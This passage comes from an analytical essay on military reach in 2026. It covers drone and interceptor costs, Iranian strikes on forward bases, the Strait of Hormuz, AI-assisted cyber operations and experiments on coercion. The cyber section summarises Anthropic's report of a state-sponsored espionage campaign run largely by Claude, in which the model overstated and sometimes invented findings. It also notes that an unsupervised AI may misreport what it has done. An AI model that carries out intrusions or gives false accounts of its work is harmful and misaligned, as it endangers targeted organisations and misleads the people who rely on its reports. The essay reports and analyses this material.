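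The other limitation was the number of drones. When CSIS published its estimate in June, it reported that LUCAS was not yet in serial production. Boot writes that the American military fielded only 16,000 drones in 2026 and hoped to have 300,000 by 2027, while Ukraine planned to build seven million in 2026. Many of Ukraine's are small front-line models, but the gap suggests that the richest state will not necessarily be the first to benefit from cheap drones.

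### Interceptors and empty magazines

Defending forward bases used up interceptors quickly. By 4 March Iran had launched about 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones. Boot reports that the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors in 16 days. At $3.4 million each, they cost about $5.8 billion. One Patriot interceptor costs as much as 97 Shahed drones, and one interceptor for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at high altitude, costs as much as 360.

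Those ratios are the worst case. Guns, small interceptor drones and laser-guided rockets can also bring down a Shahed, which flies at about 120 miles an hour and doesn't manoeuvre. Patriots and THAAD are mainly for ballistic missiles, which cost the attacker far more than $35,000. But Boot argues that American forces had not fielded low-cost drone defences before the war, so they sometimes had to use whatever was available. Gulf states then signed agreements with Ukraine, whose interceptor drones can cost as little as $1,000. If those drones work as well in the Gulf as Boot says they do in Ukraine, defending a base against drones could become much cheaper.

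According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, the war used about half of the American stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors and about a third of its Tomahawks, JASSMs and naval Standard Missiles. Oliverio reports that the Congressional Budget Office puts the figure for interceptors at two-thirds. The two estimates may start from different stocks or cover different missiles, but on either one, factories will need years to replace what was used. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Tomahawk, THAAD and Patriot stocks will take three years or more to recover, and that stocks of two of the Standard Missiles will take about two years.

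CSIS thinks enough missiles remain for any plausible turn in the war with Iran, so the shortage matters most elsewhere. The United States has already delayed the delivery of 400 Tomahawks to Japan. In the two-state example, each unit of home strength moved the point of equality by 62.5 km. If a distant war left A with 90 usable units instead of 100, its point of equality with a second rival that had stayed out of the war would move 625 km closer to A until the missiles were replaced.

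AI may cause a military to run out of munitions sooner, because finding targets faster lets it fire faster while the rate of production stays the same. Better software could save interceptors by predicting which incoming drones will miss, or by assigning the cheapest weapon that can stop each one. It would save the most where attackers arrive in large numbers, which in this war meant the bases closest to Iran.

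### Forward bases within Iran's range

Iran's strikes hit aircraft hangars, fuel and munitions stores, command buildings, barracks and dining halls. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) lists over 200 successful strikes in seven countries and describes a systematic effort to hit radars and communications. Iran also damaged tanker aircraft and an airborne warning plane, which carries a large radar and directs other aircraft. Some of the damaged planes were parked in the open in predictable places.

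Published counts of the damage differ because they cover different images and kinds of target. CSIS examined 122 damaged structures and estimated repairs at $2.2–5.1 billion. The Washington Post found 228, so CSIS scaled its estimate up in proportion, to $4.0–9.4 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington research group, estimated $5 billion. All of these figures are probably too low because satellite imagery is restricted. The Pentagon's totals leave out base damage because it hasn't decided which bases to rebuild or how much host countries will pay.

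The coalition's defences performed well, intercepting up to 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and drones. Even at that rate, about 250 of the roughly 2,500 launched by day five would have got through. By the time of the June agreement, thirteen Americans had died and about 400 had been injured. The deadliest attack on American soldiers, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six.

Brookings concludes that American bases and surface ships are no longer safe from attack. In the 1991 war, one Iraqi missile killed 28 Americans in Saudi Arabia, but Iraq's other missiles did little damage to bases, and in 2003 American forces operated in the region almost freely. Iran is much weaker than China or Russia, both of which have built larger arsenals for striking such bases and ships. Cheap drones add to the exposure that Porter predicted in 2014, because they are easy to hide and a Shahed can fly up to 1,500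 miles, far enough to reach every American base in the Gulf.

Even partial damage to a forward base could greatly reduce a state's reach. In the two-state example, A kept 50 of its 100 units at a base 8,000 km out, which put the point of equality with B at 8,375 km. If attacks and self-defence take 5 units from the base, the point moves back only to about 8,060 km. If they take 10, the base has 40 units left against the 44 that B can apply there. B then dominates the area around the base, and the point of equality moves back to 5,750 km. A would have done better to keep all 100 units at home, which would have put the point at 7,500 km.

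The United States was nowhere near that threshold in 2026. CSIS found "little evidence" that the attacks had materially restricted American operations, and Brookings accepts that Iran did not stop the United States from projecting power. Commanders had moved many people out of the bases or under cover beforehand, and Iran's launches fell by 80–90 per cent after about five days. Repair crews can fill a runway crater within hours.

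That reply is convincing for this war, but less so for a longer one or a stronger opponent. Most of the buildings that Iran hit were unusable afterwards, and the United States cannot quickly replace an airborne warning aircraft or a large radar. It also depended on allies to limit the damage from the attacks. Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 500 missiles and 1,300 drones by 3 March, and although they probably overcounted, CSIS credits them with much of the air defence effort. A base on an isolated Pacific island would not have neighbours to help defend it.

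### Permission from host states

Using a forward base also requires the host country's consent. Brookings reports that several Gulf and European allies publicly restricted American use of their bases during the war. Others were more accommodating. According to Small Wars Journal, most of the JASSMs fired in the days before the ceasefire came from aircraft at British air bases. Britain was still within reach of retaliation, and in March a drone hit RAF Akrotiri, a British base in Cyprus.

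A refusal of access has the same effect as an increase in distance. In the earlier calculation for a surveillance drone, doubling the distance to base from 1,500 to 3,000 km more than tripled the number of aircraft needed, with or without software pilots. Aircraft flying from home need fewer bases but may still have to cross other countries' airspace.

Iran tried to exploit this dependence. Its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, threatened that the region would no longer shield American bases, and Iranian attacks on the Gulf states killed at least 30 people, mostly civilians. If such attacks lead a host government to expel foreign forces, they achieve more than bombing those forces' runways could. By late 2026 the Gulf states had not expelled American forces. Brookings thinks that allies in the Middle East, Europe and Asia are reconsidering American access. But it also thinks that Gulf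 governments have become less likely to let China build a base, because Beijing helped Iran attack them.

### The Strait of Hormuz

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran but could not keep the Strait of Hormuz open, although the strait is only about 40 km wide at its narrowest point. Iran closed it to most traffic with mines, missiles and drones, and oil prices rose steeply. Brookings reports that the US Navy was reluctant to send destroyers into the Gulf regularly, although it operated safely outside. This resembles the short zone of access denial that Biddle and Oelrich predicted.

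Iran sits beside a strait that carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Few weak states have such a position, so the same weapons would give most of them much less influence. Iran also didn't need to sink many ships, because a tanker's owner and insurer may refuse a voyage over a small risk of hitting a mine, even though a navy would accept that risk in wartime.

The United States answered with its own blockade, which began on 13 April according to AFP's *What we know about Iran-US deal to end war* (2026). About 20 surface warships enforced it, and by late October it had cost $1.5 billion. Even if the ships enforced it for only half of that period, it cost about $16 million a day, less than a hundredth of the daily cost of the first week's bombing. For a distant navy, turning merchant ships away outside the Gulf is far cheaper than fighting along the Iranian coast.

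The strait was only partly open at the start of December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that American forces had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out through it in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude, roughly what passed through in 100 days before the war. Iran claimed daily mine strikes on ships, which outside monitors struggled to confirm, and the Americans destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week. The escorts have been largely successful but expensive, and Iran, fighting from its own coast, needs only a steady supply of cheap drones and mines to keep them necessary.

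### What the June agreement conceded

A ceasefire followed 39 days of bombing, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June. In the main exchange described in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would dilute its stockpile of highly enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely. AP considered the waiver a major American concession.

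*Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reports that the text left the future of the nuclear programme to later talks. Under the American draft, the sanctions would not end permanently, and AP's *US officials reveal details of Iran agreement after days of secrecy* reports that ships would pass through Hormuz without tolls for only 60 days. Iran's Mehr news agency published a version that also included $24 billion in unfrozen assets, an end to the blockade and an American withdrawal from Iran's vicinity. Mehr said this was not the final text, so these terms are better evidence of what Iran wanted than of what the United States granted.

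Iran's promise to dilute its uranium is the best evidence that the bombing worked as coercion, since governments rarely give up such material willingly. But Iran received sanctions relief in return, and it had closed the strait, so the agreement reflects pressure on both sides. Boot points out that the campaign had neither toppled the regime nor secured Iran's nearly 1,000 pounds of uranium. The campaign did kill the supreme leader and badly damage Iran's armed forces.

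The truce soon broke down. By 27 June the United States was striking Iran again over an attack on a cargo ship, and Iran was attacking American sites in the Gulf (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that Washington seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, in the hope that Tehran would eventually yield on its nuclear programme. This arrangement would give Iran a formal role in a waterway that ships had used freely before the war.

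Negotiators returned to the same trade in September. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) describes a plan for Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade. AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*, published on the eve of the American midterm elections, reports that Iran's foreign minister also demanded the removal of recent sanctions and fewer American troops in the region. A smaller presence would increase the distance the United States had to overcome in any future war.

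The same AFP report mentions American voters' unhappiness with the war and with fuel prices, an example of the loss-of-interest gradient. The United States had lost few soldiers and could afford the bombing, but its public had less reason than Iran's government to tolerate a long conflict. Drones and stand-off missiles kept American casualties low but did not protect the public from the effect on fuel prices.

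By early December 2026 there was still no lasting settlement. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, saw no need for further strikes "at this stage" because the blockade was damaging Iran's economy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026). Two days later Iran's top security official said that Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. The blockade may still extract concessions that the bombing did not, but it relies on warships waiting outside a narrow strait, a method of coercion much older than AI.

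## The record of AI-assisted cyber operations

A state can attack a computer network on another continent without sending a ship or asking an ally for an airfield. The attacker spends nothing extra on transport and risks no pilots, which may also weaken the loss-of-interest gradient. Cyber power is therefore the kind of power most likely to have no loss-of-strength gradient, and AI could give states much more of it.

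The documented operations are good evidence that AI reduces the labour needed to break into networks, but much weaker evidence that break-ins make a government, near or distant, change its policy.

### Where distance still matters

*Bandwidth Cascades*, a 2013 article on how cyber conflicts spread, argues that proximity should be irrelevant online because an attack can start anywhere, but that neighbours should still clash more often because they have more territorial disputes. Its two cases also suggest that geography can affect the attack itself.

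The first is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. The plant's control network had no open connection to the internet, so someone probably carried the software in. An attacker who needs a person inside the building still faces much of the usual difficulty of operating at a distance. Stuxnet may have destroyed more than 1,000 of Iran's 8,528 centrifuges, about 12 per cent. The damage slowed enrichment but did not stop it.

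In the second case, attackers flooded Georgian government websites with traffic during the 2008 war with Russia. Nearly half of Georgia's thirteen internet connections ran through Russia, which made it easier to block and reroute Georgian traffic. A distant attacker could have flooded the websites but would not have had those cables on its territory. Georgia had only seven internet users per 100 people, so it lost less than a more computerized country would have.

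### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The best-documented AI-run operation used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the model against about 30 organizations in several countries. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the attackers got into about one target in seven.

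People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80–90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person reviewed the results in 5 to 20 minutes. If people do only 10–20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

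That increase applies to near and distant targets alike, so it mostly raises home strength. Some of the work could also flatten the information gradient, because Claude mapped networks it had never encountered and judged which stolen records were valuable, and human analysts would probably find both tasks harder in an unfamiliar country. But Anthropic did not compare familiar targets with unfamiliar ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

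Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, and these errors are probably less common now. They would matter more in coercion than in espionage, where a false report wastes some time. A government that wrongly believes it can switch off a rival's power grid may make a threat it can't carry out.

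The attackers were also vulnerable because they relied on an American company's service. Anthropic banned their accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation and notified the affected organizations. A state that ran a model on its own computers would avoid this problem, and Anthropic would not see its operations because it can observe only the use of its own models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in recommending AI for defence.

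### Speed, intensity and control

Stealing data is easier than causing damage at a chosen moment. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains the difference by a trade-off between three things an attacker wants:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- **Intensity** is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches.
- **Control** is the attacker's command of the target system and of what happens when the attack begins.

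In a cyber operation, more speed, intensity or control usually means less of the other two. A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. A more intense attack needs deeper or wider access, so the victim is more likely to notice it. Careful control takes time and usually means keeping the attack narrow. These trade-offs arise because hackers work through somebody else's system and have to stay hidden until they act.

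Maschmeyer tested this on five operations against Ukraine, all of which he attributes to groups sponsored by Russia:

| Operation | Months to prepare | Result | Time until the victim recovered | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | Disrupted computers days before the vote | Within 20 hours | Negligible |
| Power companies in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 | Cut power to 230,000 people | 6 hours | Negligible |
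| Power substation near Kyiv, 2016 | 31 | Cut power around midnight | 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 | Destroyed data on a huge scale | Lasting damage | Measurable |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 | Disrupted a small number of systems | No figure | Negligible |

The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid took the longest to prepare, and engineers reversed both by switching to manual control. In 2015 the hackers spent 14 months learning to operate the equipment, then caused an outage equal to about 0.015 per cent of the country's daily electricity use. In 2016 they had software that could in theory have damaged machinery, but they got the network addresses wrong and that part of the attack failed. NotPetya did measurably reduce Ukraine's economic output by spreading automatically, but its makers could not control the spread, and it also hit companies far outside Ukraine, such as the Danish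 shipping line Maersk.

Russia had several advantages in attacking Ukraine. Russians and Ukrainians have close linguistic and cultural ties, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. A state attacking a country on another continent would have few of these advantages. Russia still needed 19 months to cut power for six hours, so an attack on a distant country by similar methods would probably have taken longer.

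AI most clearly improves speed. Suppose an attacker needs 6 months to study a familiar country's power grid and 18 months to study an unfamiliar one, plus 6 months in either case waiting for an opportunity to get in. The totals are 12 and 24 months. If AI made the study five times faster, the totals would fall to 7.2 and 9.6 months, and the gap between the two countries would shrink from 12 months to 2.4, flattening the information gradient. The waiting would still take 6 months, however good the AI was. In 2015 the hackers got in only because somebody at a power company opened an attachment about Ukraine's railways.

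AI has a mixed effect on intensity. It lets an attacker work on many networks at once, as in the campaign against 30 organizations, but each extra network adds another group of people who might discover the operation.

Control is the hardest of the three to judge. AI could test an attack on a simulated copy of the target and catch errors like the wrong addresses in 2016. But if the AI acts without supervision, the attacker also has to control it, and it may misreport what it has done or damage systems the attacker wanted to leave alone. Requiring human approval at each step restores some control and slows the operation somewhat, although the approvals in Anthropic's examples took only minutes.

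Military organizations may take much longer to carry out cyber operations. War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of the US military's Cyber Command mainly to habits inherited from intelligence work. Its operations can take weeks or months, even when they could help in a crisis within hours. Faster software won't help much if the delay comes from how the command is organized.

Some critics doubt that the trade-off makes cyber operations as weak as Maschmeyer suggests, and Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer overlooked several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. AI gives the critics a new argument. The trade-off holds only when everything else stays the same, so a technology that improves all three qualities at once could make attacks far more useful without removing the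 trade-off. The 2025 campaign is evidence of such an improvement for espionage, but no public case yet shows the same for sabotage.

### Volt Typhoon and the step from access to coercion

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that Microsoft named in 2023, made the most serious known attempt to prepare for sabotage over a long distance. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners warned in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had entered networks in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors, including on Guam, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because many of the targets had little value for espionage, the agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical services in a crisis. They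 did not attribute its success to AI.

This access resembles a forward base because China spent years establishing it, and once it was in place, the distance to the target hardly mattered. Its most likely military use would be to disrupt ports, power or communications to slow American forces on their way to Taiwan, which would steepen the American gradient. In the two-state example, raising A's loss from 8 to 9 units per 1,000 km moves the point of equality about 440 km closer to A, from 7,500 to roughly 7,060 km. The shift would last only as long as the disruption, but a few days could matter if an invasion had just begun.

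Coercion also requires the other government to know about the danger and believe that giving in will remove it. Unlike a bomber, access to a network loses much of its value when the enemy knows about it. As Maschmeyer explains on Lawfare, a victim who discovers an intruder can cancel stolen passwords, repair the flaw and delete the malicious software.

The value of such a threat is roughly

threatened harm = q × h

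where h is the harm the attack would do and q is the chance that the access survives the warning. If a blackout would cost B $10 billion and the access has a one-in-ten chance of surviving B's search, the threat is worth only $1 billion. A vague warning gives less away but is also easier to ignore.

China may have tried a vague threat. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a warning. By then the United States already knew about the campaign and was looking for the intruders. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI had removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked American routers. The agencies can't be sure they found every intruder, though, and that doubt may have some deterrent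 effect.

Criminals don't need to prove that they could attack, because they do the damage first. A ransomware gang locks a company's files and then sells the key. A state could try the same on another state, but the pressure would last only until the victim restored its systems. Ukraine's election commission restored its systems from backups in time for the vote. To keep the 230,000 people affected in 2015 without power for a month, the attackers would have needed to cause 120 six-hour outages in a row, and after the first one the engineers knew to switch to manual control.

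### Cyber operations in the war with Iran

In 2026 American forces used cyber operations alongside bombing. This avoids some of these difficulties, because disabling a command network for an hour can be enough if the aircraft arrive during that hour. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes General Caine as saying that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors and left it unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively".

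Iran's large missile and drone attacks in the first days show that Caine's description was too strong. The disruption may have made the response slower or less coordinated, but the United States and Israel were also jamming and bombing the same networks, and no public evidence separates the effects. Caine also did not say what AI had contributed to the cyber operations. The operations are best understood as support for a nearby air campaign. The cyber attack may have been easy to carry out from across the ocean, but the aircraft that exploited it still needed bases and tankers.

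Cyber operations offered Iran a way to reach the American mainland, which its missiles can't hit. CSIS analysts quoted by GovCIO Media expected Iran to retaliate this way and pointed to its earlier attacks on American banks and industrial control systems. Weak states may therefore gain more reach from cyber operations than strong states, which have other ways to do harm at a distance. But in the later bargaining, Iran's hold over the Strait of Hormuz gave it far more visible influence than any ability to break into distant computers.

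### How often targets give in

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness have counted publicly known cyber incidents between rival states, meaning pairs with a history of hostility. Their dataset has grown over the years, and its later versions also record whether the target made a concession:

| Period covered | Incidents | Share followed by a concession or change in behaviour | Approximate number |
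|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | 192 | 5% | 10 |
| 2000–2016 | 272 | 4% | 11 |
| 2000–2020 | 433 | 2.8% | 12 |

The first row comes from *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018), the second from *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), and the third from the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The number of incidents more than doubled between the first version and the last, while the number of concessions hardly changed.

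Even these few concessions are not clear victories for cyber operations. Valeriano and Jensen found that the concessions were temporary and that each of their 11 cases also involved other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. Most of the concessions came from long American campaigns to counter Chinese or Russian spying. American cyber operations against North Korea's missile tests had an important goal and a distant target, but they failed to stop the programme.

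The low rate partly reflects what the attackers wanted. About 61 per cent of the incidents up to 2020 were espionage, in which the attacker usually wants information rather than a concession. Even if all 12 concessions came from the other 169 or so incidents, the rate would be only about 7 per cent. States also choose cyber operations when they want to avoid a bigger fight. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, attackers flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic, a much milder response than a missile strike. A government that used cyber operations for more ambitious aims might have more success or provoke a war.

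The cyber conflicts in the data are strongly regional. In the first version of the dataset, which covered 2001–2011, 20 of 126 rival pairs had clashed online, and three-quarters of those 20 were regional rivals. Valeriano and Maness later found that pairs not involving the United States were still overwhelmingly regional, although the most active pair was the United States and China.

In a roundtable (Choucri, Burton and colleagues, 2016) on *Cyber War Versus Cyber Realities*, the political scientist Paul Diehl objected that most rivalries are regional anyway. If three-quarters of all 126 rival pairs were regional too, near and distant rivals would be equally likely to clash online. The regional pattern is therefore evidence about whom states quarrel with, as in the studies of conventional wars, and doesn't show that distant attacks are harder to carry out.

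Diehl also doubted that public sources could capture most incidents. News reports are more likely to cover an attack on the United States than one between two small countries, which would make distant attacks look more common than they are. Failed attacks rarely become public, which makes cyber operations look more effective than they are, while secret concessions would make them look less effective. These errors make the exact percentages unreliable, but there would have to be a great many secret concessions for cyber coercion to count as a success.

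Evidence from the battlefield is similar. Valeriano and Maness cite a study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov of 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016, which found no discernible effect on the fighting. All of these data end before AI could run an attack, so they can serve as a baseline for judging AI's effect but can't test it.

### Repeated attacks and faster repairs

The best argument that AI will change this record is that it makes attacks easy enough to repeat. Anthropic notes that the 2025 campaign relied mainly on ordinary, freely available tools, and expects less experienced groups to be able to run similar campaigns. A state that loses access to a network could immediately look for another way in.

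Repeated attempts could matter a great deal to coercion, which often requires access to particular targets rather than whichever are open. Suppose an attacker needs to hold three particular networks at once, and each attempt to get into one has a 15 per cent chance of success, roughly the rate in the 2025 campaign. With one attempt at each network, the chance of getting into all three is about 0.3 per cent. With ten independent attempts at each, it rises to about 52 per cent.

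Those attempts are not really independent, because the defender can learn from each one. If every failed attempt halves the chance that the next will succeed, ten attempts at each network give the attacker only about a 2 per cent chance of getting into all three. Whether being able to repeat attacks easily makes coercion practical therefore depends mostly on how quickly defenders respond, and AI is changing that too.

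The 2026 figures on software flaws show both attackers and defenders speeding up. The technology site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400. Most of those attacks have nothing to do with coercion between states, and some of this year's flaws may not attract attackers until later.

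Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone repairs it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller software makers are struggling to keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-discovered flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a confirmed repair.

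Users then have to install the repair. Suppose attackers need 20 days to learn to exploit a newly published flaw, and a water company needs 30 days to test and install the repair. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI halves both times, it is exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days but the company still needs 30, because it can't shut down its pumps whenever an update arrives, it is exposed for 28 days. Rushing an update can also cause failures. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to urgent patching, according to the Associated Press.

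A rich state can hire more engineers, keep spare equipment and pay for AI that checks its networks continuously. A poor state may run old software that nobody updates, and could stay exposed for years to flaws that AI makes easy to find. The countries most open to AI-assisted attack would then be those with many computers and few people to maintain them, however far they are from the attacker.

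## Experiments and case studies on coercion by remote force

A government can suffer great harm from remote attacks without giving in. To be coerced, it must believe the harm will continue if it refuses and stop if it complies. Theorists disagree about whether threats are more or less believable when the attacker risks none of its own people's lives.

### Costly signals and cheap threats

Any government can make a threat, so a threat is informative only if a bluffing government would be unlikely to make it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev distinguishes two ways to show resolve. A government can sink costs, which means accepting losses it can't recover whatever happens next, or it can tie its hands by making it more damaging for itself to back down. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, gives the example of the American troops in West Germany during the Cold War. Their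 main job was to ensure that a Soviet invasion would kill Americans and so draw the United States into the war.

Bayes' rule shows why the cost matters:

chance of resolve = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the target's initial estimate of the chance that the attacker is resolved, a is the chance that a resolved attacker would make the deployment, and b is the chance that a bluffing one would. Suppose p is 50 per cent. If a resolved attacker would send troops 90 per cent of the time and a bluffing one 20 per cent of the time, seeing troops raises the target's estimate to 82 per cent. If both would send drones 90 per cent of the time, seeing drones leaves the estimate at 50 per cent.

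Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who has sat on the board of the drone maker Kratos, thinks this leaves out how long a war lasts. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start fighting, but its public may soon want them home. A drone campaign risks no pilots and costs less, so the government can plausibly threaten to continue it indefinitely. In Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), Zegart added that AI and autonomous refuelling could let drones keep other drones flying "for as long as victory takes".

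Suppose a government has an 80 per cent chance each month of continuing a ground campaign and a 95 per cent chance of continuing a drone campaign. The chance that it is still fighting after a year is 7 per cent with troops and 54 per cent with drones. On average the ground campaign lasts 5 months and the drone campaign 20, so the drones are the greater threat unless the troops do more than four times as much harm per month.

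The two arguments are compatible because they address different doubts. A target will learn little from a cheap deployment if it is unsure whether the attacker cares, but may find the same deployment alarming if it expects the attacker to tire, provided the drones are in fact cheap and can survive.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) tested the case for costly signals against the American record. It found that 55 per cent of American threats meant to change another state's behaviour succeeded during the Cold War, but only 25 per cent did afterwards, when technology and a volunteer army had made force cheaper to use. Sechser notes in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that these rates are based on 11 threats in the first period and 8 in the second. Counting three doubtful successes as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27 per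 cent, which removes nearly all of the difference.

Sechser's own explanation for the failures is that force is "not cheap enough". In 2011 the United States could easily bomb Libya, but President Obama had ruled out ground troops, and Muammar Gaddafi knew it. An opponent may therefore infer from an attacker's efforts to avoid casualties how little it is prepared to lose. This would also explain why drones might not help. They reduce what an attacker must sacrifice in the first stage of a war, but a stubborn opponent is waiting to see whether the attacker will make the sacrifices needed in the last stage.

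### What officers and players said they would do

Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at two American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the results suggested that high-cost threats are less credible than theorists assume and that drones can signal resolve. Zegart limits the claim to states with armed drones facing opponents without them, and to future aircraft that resemble uncrewed fighter jets. This one-sided advantage may be short-lived because armed drones are spreading. In Perry World House's *Watch Now* (2020), the political scientist Michael Boyle counted 38 countries with them, up from one in 2000.

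The officers know more about war than most survey respondents, but they were judging threats in a classroom. Governments that send officers to American war colleges are mostly on good terms with Washington, so the sample probably includes few officers from countries that the United States would try to coerce.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied what a state does when it loses a drone. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed aircraft with four people on board.

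All three teams whose scenario included a dead crew recommended military strikes. None of the four drone teams did, and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to choose strikes, this exact split would occur by chance once in 35 times. The result is unlikely to be luck, but seven games are too few to show how large the effect is.

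Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American officers had similar results. The officers chose from five possible responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious than an attack on a drone, even if nobody dies.

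Governments have behaved similarly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

This restraint makes a crisis less likely to become a war, but it weakens drones as a tool of coercion. If the attacker won't retaliate for a lost drone, the defender can shoot drones down at little risk. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and found in a separate war game that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones. However, three of the four drone teams worried that losing a drone would make them look weak, and one planned to send fighter jets to escort later drones, which would have put pilots back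 in danger.

### Public support and automated threats

Americans have usually supported drone strikes. The Washington research group CNAS (2016) cites two polls from February 2013 that put approval of strikes on suspected terrorists at 65 and 75 per cent. In a later CNAS experiment, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017), researchers asked experts and the public whether they would send aircraft into contested areas, shoot down a rival's aircraft or escalate after a loss. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 per cent were willing to send drones into contested territory, and that people were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

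Support for drone strikes depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The political scientist Sarah Kreps found that it fell from about 52 per cent to between 27 and 29 per cent when the question mentioned civilian harm or doubt about whether the targets were fighters. An opponent could therefore erode support for a drone campaign by publicizing its victims, without killing any soldiers.

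Attitudes to AI weapons also depend on the opponent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, in which support for building such weapons rose to 53 per cent if another country was believed to be developing them. That support does not necessarily extend to fighting a long war with them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study from 2026, notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often used terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

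The closest experimental test of whether AI makes threats more believable concerns nuclear weapons. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

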